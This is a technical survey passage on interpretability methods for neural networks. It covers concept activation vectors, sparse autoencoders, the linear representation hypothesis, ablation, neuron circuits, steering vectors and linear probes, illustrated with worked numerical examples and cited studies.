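The method produces a vector even if the "concept" is a random set of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures for comparison. They keep a result only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the vector has no consistent relation to the class. A score well below 0.5 also passes, and means that the concept counts against the class. In two widely used image classifiers, the results included sensible links between red and fire engines, stripes and zebras, and Siberian huskies and dogsleds, although none of these concepts was a label in either classifier.

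A concept activation vector captures whatever distinguishes the examples from the random pictures, which may be more than the researcher intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits. One remedy is to replace the random pictures with related ones, because a classifier trained to separate stripes from dots and meshes can't rely on features that all patterned surfaces share.

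The direction used to detect a concept can also differ from the direction in which adding the concept changes the activations. Suppose adding stripes to a picture raises unit 1 by 1, while a brighter background raises both units by the same amount. A classifier that ignores the background has to use the weights (1, −1), which are at a 45-degree angle to the change caused by stripes, (1, 0). The TCAV score measures the response to a step along (1, −1), which lowers unit 2 as well, although adding stripes leaves unit 2 unchanged.

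Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a classifier's weights and a change in activations are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of d numbers. If one unit's scale is doubled, a change along that unit doubles, but the classifier's weight on that unit must halve to give the same output. Researchers can treat the two as one direction only after choosing how to measure lengths and angles in the layer, and most studies make that choice without mentioning it.

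### Finding directions without choosing concepts

Concept activation vectors can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that looks for directions without any labels. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, define it in two steps. The encoder turns a layer's activations a into a much longer list of latent activations, z = ReLU(aW), and the decoder rebuilds the original activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, zD. Each row of D is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts W and D to minimise

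‖a − zD‖² + λR(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many latents at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the most common version, R(z) is the sum of the latent activations. Other versions set a fixed limit on how many latents can be active. Without such a penalty or limit, an SAE could rebuild the activations from almost any large set of directions, and there would be no reason to expect a latent to match a feature. In the two-unit layer, if no two of A, B and C are ever active together, an SAE with three latents can rebuild every input exactly using one latent at a time.

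Researchers then inspect and label the latents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews findings such as a latent for words beginning with "w" in the small language model Pythia-70M and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Faults of sparse autoencoders

The reconstruction is never exact, partly because the penalty makes active latents too weak. For a single feature of strength s, the SAE minimises (s − z)² + λz, which gives z = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, it records a feature of strength 1 as 0.9. A fixed limit on the number of active latents avoids this shrinkage, but features can still interfere with each other. If the encoder reads the two-unit layer along A, B and C, it gives A and B only 0.5 each when both are active, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. Bhalla and colleagues, studying a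 language model, analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. An SAE that passes this test may still miss almost 15% of the variance, and the missing part could be important.

A second fault is absorption, in which a latent for a general concept is inactive when a latent for a more specific one is active. The penalty causes this. Suppose one direction of length 1 stands for "tennis", another at right angles to it stands for what is distinctive about rackets, and a picture of a tennis racket activates both at strength 1. Two separate latents would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activations at strength √2, which adds only about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "tennis racket" latent that includes the tennis direction, and the "tennis" latent becomes inactive on some of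 the clearest pictures of tennis.

The tennis example comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* by Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), who also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the general latent gradually weakens as the specific one gets stronger. They tested SAEs trained on visual data, including some designed to arrange concepts in hierarchies, and found that both forms of absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies. A concept may therefore be present even when its latent is inactive.

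The latents an SAE learns also depend on its size. A broad latent in a small SAE may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, and two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different latents. This raises the worry that the latents are products of the SAE's settings and have little to do with the network.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer some evidence against that worry. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, a small SAE with a suitable sparsity setting should find the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two models that turn a text into a single vector. In SAEs with around 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained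 on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method that ranks directions by variance, mostly had no overlap and never more than 15%.

The theory also predicts that splitting eventually reverses, and in several cases it did. A latent for a broad category disappeared as the SAE grew and came back when it grew further. Splitting may therefore happen partly because SAEs are too small. Still, about 30% of the latents did not persist, and agreement between SAEs doesn't show that the network uses the features they share.

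### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind both methods is the assumption that concepts have directions at all, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The phrase appeared in 447 new papers in 2025 alone, by the count of Lee and colleagues, who complain that few of those papers treat it as something that could turn out to be false. They distinguish two versions, which they take from an earlier analysis by Smith:

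- The strong form holds that all the features a network uses are represented by linear directions.
- The weak form holds that some of them are.

Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. The early examples came from word embeddings, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Researchers have since found directions in language models for the sentiment of a film review, grammatical number, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning and many other properties.

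Whether a concept appears to be carried by a direction often depends on how researchers define the concept. One experiment used a language model trained only on the moves of Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces. Linear probes that classified the piece on a square as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. Probes at the fourth layer were right 99% of the time when they instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model encoded the board along directions, but the researchers had first tested for the wrong feature.

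The choice of test data also matters. GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of analogies like the one about kings and queens on an early benchmark, but fewer than 30% on a larger one. Some relations seem to have no direction, even when a model has learned them well. In two language models, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives. Linear relations tended to appear when the paired names occurred together often in the training text.

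A counterexample can't refute the weak form, since its defenders can always reply that the feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers test one feature at a time and state the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. Researchers should also say whether they claim that a linear rule can read the feature from the activations or that the network's later computation uses it.

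The main mathematical arguments for linear directions apply only to the last layer of a language model, but in experiments linear directions are usually clearest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

### Circles, curves and subspaces

The strong form is easier to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough. Researchers found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day is about 51 degrees further around, the reading along Monday's direction is the cosine of the day's angle. Tuesday and Sunday, on either side of Monday, both score 0.62, so this reading doesn't distinguish them. Other directions separate the days but can't preserve their circular order, because a line doesn't loop back to its start. Lee and colleagues list similar results for months, a spiral for the numbers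 in two-digit addition, and a set of concentric layers for the position of a token in an older kind of network.

The circle needs two directions, whose weighted sums form a two-dimensional subspace. Similarly, the weighted sums of k independent directions form a k-dimensional subspace. Subspaces lie between a single direction, where k is 1, and the whole layer, where k is the number of units. The "blocks" of Xiao and colleagues are subspaces whose k directions are all single units. In general, a subspace need not line up with any unit, and the same is true of a direction.

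Whether the circle counts against the hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. The circle contradicts the strong form stated by Lee and colleagues, in which each feature has one direction. Yao and colleagues argue that a linear feature can have more than one dimension, and they treat the days of the week as a feature that needs a two-dimensional subspace. On that reading, activations can still be sums of separate features, but not every feature is a single direction.

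Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such cases are common. They wrote template sentences that varied a single concept, such as age, temperature, colour or day of the week, and recorded the activations at layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, with similar values close together. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it.

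To test whether the model uses the shapes its activations form, Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This is better evidence than the shapes alone, because sentences that differ in only one thing tend to produce tidy shapes anyway. The researchers still describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, and leave open whether the activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

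The five SAE designs that Bhalla and colleagues tested spread each of these shapes over many partly redundant latents, each active on one region. In principle, an SAE could represent a circle in a two-dimensional subspace with two latents, plus a few more because latent activations can't be negative. When the shape represented calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade. Anyone who labelled these latents one at a time would get a list of detectors for particular digits and decades, and might never notice that together they represent time.

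This provides another explanation for the instability of SAEs. There are many equally good ways to cut a curve into pieces, so two SAEs may cut it differently and both be right. Peng and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to differences in size and training data. The curve explanation may hold for concepts on a continuous scale, such as years, and theirs for yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a text mentions tennis.

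### One concept in different kinds of image

A concept with a clear direction may not have the same direction in every type of picture. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 image networks on ten kinds of change, such as from two to three, from clean to dirty and from young to old. They divided the pictures for each change into types, which for numbers were handwritten digits, raised fingers, groups of dots and groups of rendered objects.

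Within each type, they matched pictures of two with similar pictures of three and subtracted one picture's activations from the other's. If "one more" has a direction, these differences should point roughly the same way. To test this, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences for the rest, and measured the cosine similarity between that average and the left-out pair's difference. They also compared the average difference for one type, such as digits, with the individual differences for another, such as fingers.

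Within a type, the differences agreed more than chance would predict in 99.1% of tests, across all networks and concepts. This test is fairly easy to pass. For the change from two to three, the average difference is the average activations for three minus those for two, however the pictures are paired, so a network can pass if those two averages reliably differ. Across types, only 52.2% of tests succeeded. The rate was 99.3% for dog to horse and 94.6% for young to old, where visual signs such as wrinkles stay much the same across types. It was 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet.

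The results depended heavily on how the network was trained. For a vision transformer trained on class labels, 8 of the 12 comparisons between types of number picture were no better than chance. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, passed all 12. Captions may help because they use the same word for three fingers and three dots, although the study did not test this. CLIP's directions still differed between types, with cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.29 across types and 0.51 to 0.74 within a type.

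A direction for "three" fitted to pictures of digits may fail when reused on pictures of fingers, even in a network where each type of picture has a usable direction of its own. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this by using the direction from one type to classify pictures of another, with a few pictures of the new type to set the midpoint. Accuracy tended to be higher in networks whose directions agreed more across types.

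## Which units and directions does the network rely on?

A unit can respond reliably to stripes and still have no effect on the label "zebra". The next layer may give that unit almost no weight, or other units may cancel its effect. Researchers use ablation to test whether a network relies on a unit. They replace the unit's activation with a constant, usually zero or its average over many inputs, and measure how much the output changes.

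In the table of animals in the first section, unit 1 has an average activation of 1.75. Ablating the unit by fixing it at that value turns both the zebra and the horse into (1.75, 1), so no later layer can tell them apart. This makes stripes harder to recognise, even though no threshold on unit 1 could detect stripes. So a unit can also matter to the output without responding clearly to the concept.

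Researchers can ablate a direction in a similar way, by setting one weighted sum of the units to its average and leaving everything at right angles to that direction unchanged. The sum of the two units averages 3 over the four animals. Lowering the zebra's sum from 4 to 3 takes 0.5 from each unit, which gives (2.5, 0.5). Raising the lion's sum from 2 to 3 adds 0.5 to each unit, which also gives (2.5, 0.5), so the striped animal and the plain one now have the same values on both units.

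Ablation can also miss units that matter. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 for striped animals and 0 for plain ones, and the next layer uses their sum, capped at 1. Setting either unit to zero changes nothing, because the other one is enough. Setting both to zero removes the signal for stripes. A researcher who ablated the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

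### Class selectivity and overall performance

The dispute over selective units began with Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They asked whether the units that respond most selectively to one class are the ones an image classifier needs most. For each unit, they averaged the activation over the test images of each class. If μ₁ is the highest of these averages and μ₂ is the average over all the other classes, the unit's selectivity index is

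(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

The index ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one class. If a unit's average activation is 4 for zebras and 1 for everything else, its index is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose. In networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this damage was only 0.095. A value of 1 would mean that the more selective of two units always did more damage when zeroed. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, zeroing selective units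 also did no more damage than zeroing others.

Batch normalisation made the CIFAR-10 networks less selective and better able to withstand losing many units. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods that explain networks through such units might be misleading.

Their index measures selectivity for classes, though, and many useful features belong to several classes. Suppose a network has ten classes, five of them vehicles, and a perfect wheel detector has an average activation of 4 for each vehicle class and 0 for the rest. Then μ₁ is 4, μ₂ is 16/9, and the index is only about 0.38. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also captures information about several classes, and got similar results. But they did not measure selectivity for features such as wheels, and they say it is unclear whether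 their findings extend to that kind of selectivity.

### Damage to particular classes

The other limitation was that they measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured it for each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Such losses barely change the average, because a fall of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

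The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered the accuracy of at least one class by over 10 points, although none of these removals lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage caused by removing it. Removing more selective units tended to do less damage overall, but more damage to the worst-hit class. The two sets of results are compatible because a selective unit matters a great deal to a few classes and hardly at all to the rest.

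Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes after each ablation somewhat exaggerates the damage, since a few classes will lose accuracy by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a loss of 50 points, and the affected classes make sense given what the unit detects. Removing the waterfall unit reduced accuracy most for "waterfall", followed by "fountain" and "hot spring".

Removing units in groups gave a clearer result. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss reduced accuracy on that class most. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference.

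Bau and colleagues used a similar design in their 2020 study of VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much each one mattered to a class on the training images. They then removed sets of units and tested the network on different images, to guard against units that ranked highly by chance. The network had to tell one kind of scene from all the others, and guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

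| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 that matter most to "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing only the top four units, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered the accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0%. Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing a class's top 20 units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

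This design shows that a few units carry most of what the layer contributes to recognising a given class. It doesn't directly test whether selective units matter, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them caused. But they also found that units important to many classes matched nameable concepts better than units important to one class or none. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a snow detector that helps recognise several kinds of scene can be highly selective for snow and still score low on an index of class selectivity.

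Ablation also works on networks that produce images. In a generator trained on pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that matched trees, and more than half of the tree area disappeared. The network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had covered. They could also add doors by switching on 20 door units, but only in plausible places such as a wall. The same activations produced nothing in the sky, so a unit's effect depended on what the rest of the network was generating.

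### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation has a limitation that none of these designs avoids. A network adjusts to all its units during training, so removing one afterwards shows how much the finished network depends on it, not whether the network needed such a unit to learn the task. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

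loss = classification error − α × average selectivity index.

With a positive α, training favours selective units. With a negative α, it discourages them.

Discouraging selectivity made a ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, over 2% more accurate. In a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

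Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity and found that these had become less selective too. This suggests that the selectivity had not just moved from single units to directions, as it does when rotating the animal table's axes turns a stripe unit into a combination of units.

The experiment shows that an image classifier can do well with little class selectivity in its units. An ordinary network may still rely on its selective units, even if training could have produced one that works just as well without them. The bed and waterfall units are good evidence that it does. The result is again about selectivity for classes, not for concepts such as snow or wheels.

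Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in their position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that explanations based on single units often assume, without testing, that a unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour. The experiments on separate classes support a weaker version of that assumption, in which small groups of units share responsibility.

### Neurons and SAE latents in a language model

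For several years, researchers tracing computations in language models mostly used SAE latents instead of neurons, because so many neurons each respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether avoiding neurons was necessary. They compared neurons and latents as parts of a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour.

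The behaviour was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder examples separate the subject from the verb with another noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or a whole clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The measure, m, is the score the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one.

A good circuit has to pass two tests, both of which replace activations with their averages:

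- Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally. It is (m with everything outside the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated). A perfect circuit scores 1.
- Completeness measures how much remains when the circuit itself is ablated. The formula is the same, except that the first term is m with the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0, so lower is better.

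Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If m is 4.6 when only the circuit is left intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If m is 3 when the circuit is ablated, its completeness is 2/4, or 0.5. The circuit can produce most of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can produce half of it without the circuit, a redundancy that faithfulness alone doesn't measure.

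Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by estimating each one's contribution from its activation and the slope of m. If a neuron's activation falls by 1.5 when the subject changes from plural to singular, and m rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the estimated contribution is 0.45. They then put the neurons with the highest estimates into the circuit and tested the circuit by ablation.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are, partly because the comparisons used the feedforward layer's outputs instead of its activations. Circuits made from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from outputs. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear function, which gives single neurons a special role that output coordinates lack. A single active neuron usually changes thousands of output coordinates, so a circuit may need thousands of outputs in place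 of one activation.

The other improvement was a better way to estimate the slope. The standard method averages the slope over several steps between two inputs, and circuits chosen this way still needed somewhat more neurons than SAE latents. A newer method, RelP, calculates the slope using linear approximations of the model's nonlinear steps, but the final test uses the unchanged model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the SAE latents. In this count, the same neuron at two different words is two components.

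When circuits are the same size, neurons have an advantage because they are part of the model, whereas an SAE only approximates the activations. The comparison also counted the SAE's reconstruction error as a possible component of the circuit, although nobody can say what that error means. But the main test used sentences built from four templates, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each. A small circuit for such regular sentences doesn't show that neurons would do as well on every task, or that a person can understand the neurons in it.

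Arora and colleagues studied meaning in a second experiment, using a version of the model trained for conversation. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

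Rescaling the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions. This is strong evidence that the model uses that neuron. The evidence for the six groups of neurons is weaker, because the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose how strongly to intervene on each group.

### Groups of neurons that work together

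Both experiments started from a task that people had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first searched for groups of neurons and then examined what those groups did. They used the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

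1. For each prompt, they estimate how much every feedforward neuron affects the model's top prediction for the next token. The estimate is the size of the neuron's activation multiplied by the slope of the prediction's log probability. They keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. They count how often each pair of neurons appears together in these lists, and connect pairs that do so far more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
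3. An algorithm divides the resulting network of connections into tightly linked groups, or communities. They run it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. They test each community by ablation on another ten million prompts.

The tests use KL divergence, which measures how much an ablation changes the model's probabilities for the next token. If p is a token's original probability and q its new one, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is 0 if nothing changes. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if the ablation lowers a token's probability from 1 to 0.5.

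A community passes the test for a prompt if it meets three conditions. Removing it must cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping it while removing the other feedforward neurons in the same layers must cause a divergence of at most 0.2. Removing the community along with those other neurons must cause a divergence of at least 0.7, since otherwise there would be no effect to explain. For the last two conditions, a few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts stay active.

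One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested this community on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not it had passed on them.

| Change to the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all the neurons except four that are always active | 3.15 |
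| Keep only the six neurons and those four | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. For a prediction that was originally certain, a divergence of 4.99 would mean its probability had fallen below 1%, and 0.053 would mean it was still about 95%. In one example, the model completed "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six neurons its top choice was "crucial".

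It is striking that keeping only ten of the 86,016 feedforward neurons in the six layers did so little damage. But the attention layers and the other 26 feedforward layers were working normally throughout. The result shows that the kept neurons can replace what their own layers contribute after "an", but not that they could choose the next word without the rest of the model. Removing them did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons push the model towards words that don't fit, though the study does not test this.

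The group is redundant in a way that makes tests on single units misleading. Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts on which the community passed, with all other neurons in its layers removed. Removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so a researcher who ablated them one at a time would find no effect. The most powerful neuron, in layer 14, could by itself lower the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but the other five could make up for its absence. Removing it and two others raised the divergence to 2.20.

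Other communities have no such backup. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The search also shows that a neuron's activity reveals little about its importance. In a smaller comparison with one million prompts, the method found communities that passed on 9.94% of test prompts. Ranking neurons by activation alone, without the slope, reduced the figure to about 2.7%. This was slightly below the 2.91% for fake communities, made by shuffling neurons between the real ones within each layer.

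In the full search, at least one community passed on 10.3% of held-out prompts. This count is generous because the community only has to account for one layer's contribution. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to account for at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. The shuffled groups scored about 3%, which suggests that some passes come from having thousands of groups and many combinations of layers to try.

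For about nine in ten prompts, therefore, no community could account for any layer. Some of the unexplained behaviour may depend on many neurons at once, as superposition would predict. But the search can also miss small groups. It covers only the last token of a prompt, so it can't find neurons that process the numbers in "2 + 5 =" at earlier positions. It also places each neuron in only one group at each setting, although a neuron may have several functions.

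The communities it found mostly handle small, frequent choices. A language model sorted them by function, and 42.3% of those it classified completed common phrases such as "each other". Another 2.9% dealt with grammar but accounted for 15.3% of the prompts covered. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, made up 3.7% of communities and 2.9% of covered prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. They suggest that training may reserve small groups of neurons for common computations that need exact answers. They did not test this, and their method finds frequent behaviour more easily anyway.

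### Adding a direction to the activations

Researchers mostly test directions in language models by adding them to the activations, which is called steering. If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, its later layers must respond to that direction. Steering and ablation test slightly different things, because a model might respond to a direction that its own activations rarely contain, or contain only at much lower strength.

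Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied a common method called contrastive activation addition. To steer a model towards impatience, for instance, a researcher collects questions such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Each question appears twice, once followed by the impatient answer and once by the patient one. The researcher records the residual stream at one layer for both versions and subtracts the second from the first. The average of these differences is the steering vector, s. While the model is answering new questions, the method changes that layer's activations from a to

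a + λs,

where λ sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same, and the method usually needs less data than fine-tuning.

Braun tested steering vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. He used 250 pairs of answers to make each vector and 500 new questions to test it. He measured how much steering raised the score of the answer that matched the behaviour, relative to the other answer. Steering worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others. Even when it worked on average, it lowered the matching answer's relative score on some questions.

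Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Too few examples are unlikely to be the main cause of unreliable steering, because for most behaviours a vector made from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one made from 500.

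A small example shows why agreement might matter. Suppose the differences for three questions are (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−2, 0). Their average is (1.33, 0), which is close in direction to the first two but opposite to the third. Adding it would move the third question's activations towards the patient answer. Changing λ can't fix this, because the method adds the same vector for every question and a negative λ would reverse the effect on the other two.

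Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. His evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because he compared existing behaviours rather than varying how well the differences agreed. Tan and colleagues, whose earlier experiments he built on, found that the unreliability also came partly from the model's preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", and that steering had less effect when the prompts differed from those used to make the vector. Large values of λ can also make the model's writing worse, which a test with two fixed answers would not reveal.

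Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Braun made steering vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well.

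## What can be learned from a whole layer at once?

A researcher who studies a single unit or direction has to choose which one. Studying a whole layer avoids that choice, and researchers do it in two main ways. They train a classifier on all of the layer's activations to find out what can be read from them, or they compare the layer with another to see whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other.

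### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a network whose weights are fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

1. Freeze the trained network, so that nothing the probe learns can change it.
2. Run labelled inputs through the network and record one layer's activations, h, for each input.
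3. Train the classifier softmax(Wh + b) to predict the labels. W has a row of weights for each label, b has an offset for each label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs that it did not see in training.
5. Repeat with a new probe for each layer.

Each row of W is a direction, so a probe for a thousand classes fits a thousand directions at once.

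Alain and Bengio tried this on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using the same class labels as the network. The probe's error rate was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point, where the network shrinks its image and adds channels.

Part of this improvement may come from the size of the layers. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over the image, so each probe received one number per channel, and the later blocks have more channels (2,048, compared with 256 at the start). But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

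The improvement comes from information becoming easier to use, since a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layers that feed into it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The printout has at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement in the earlier layers is a by-product.

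### What a probe's accuracy can't show

A probe can be highly accurate even if the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also put probes in a small network for handwritten digits before training it, and its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. An accuracy of 98% on those layers would therefore not be evidence that training had taught the network anything, so researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

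High accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the layer after the one in the table of animals receives only the difference between the two units, which is 2 for the zebra, −2 for the tiger, 0 for the horse and 2 for the lion. A probe on the two units can use their sum to separate the striped animals from the plain ones perfectly, but the rest of the network can't distinguish the zebra from the lion because it receives 2 for both. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports a gap of this kind in language models, where syntax probing results failed to explain how well the models did on targeted syntax tests.

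A probe may also rely on a feature that merely accompanies the property of interest. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether probes could distinguish an object from its background. Probes on early layers did better than chance on natural images but only about as well as chance on images meant to test generalisation. This suggests that they had relied on superficial features that accompany objects in ordinary photographs. Testing on held-out natural images would not have revealed this.

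### Control tasks and selectivity

Another problem is that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself. If a layer preserves each word's identity, a large enough classifier can memorise the right label for every word, even if the network does not represent grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "give" drew the tag for adverbs, every "give" counted as an adverb. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies. Since these assignments have no pattern, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure is

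selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers, which process a sentence one word at a time.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

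The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, and it memorised random tags almost as well as it learned the real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer helped, but dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably help.

The large probe also often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, though the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them into a distinction that was not in the layer. But on a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, nonlinear probes were the most accurate even after tuning for selectivity, so the layer may hold some information about sentence structure in a form that simple probes miss.

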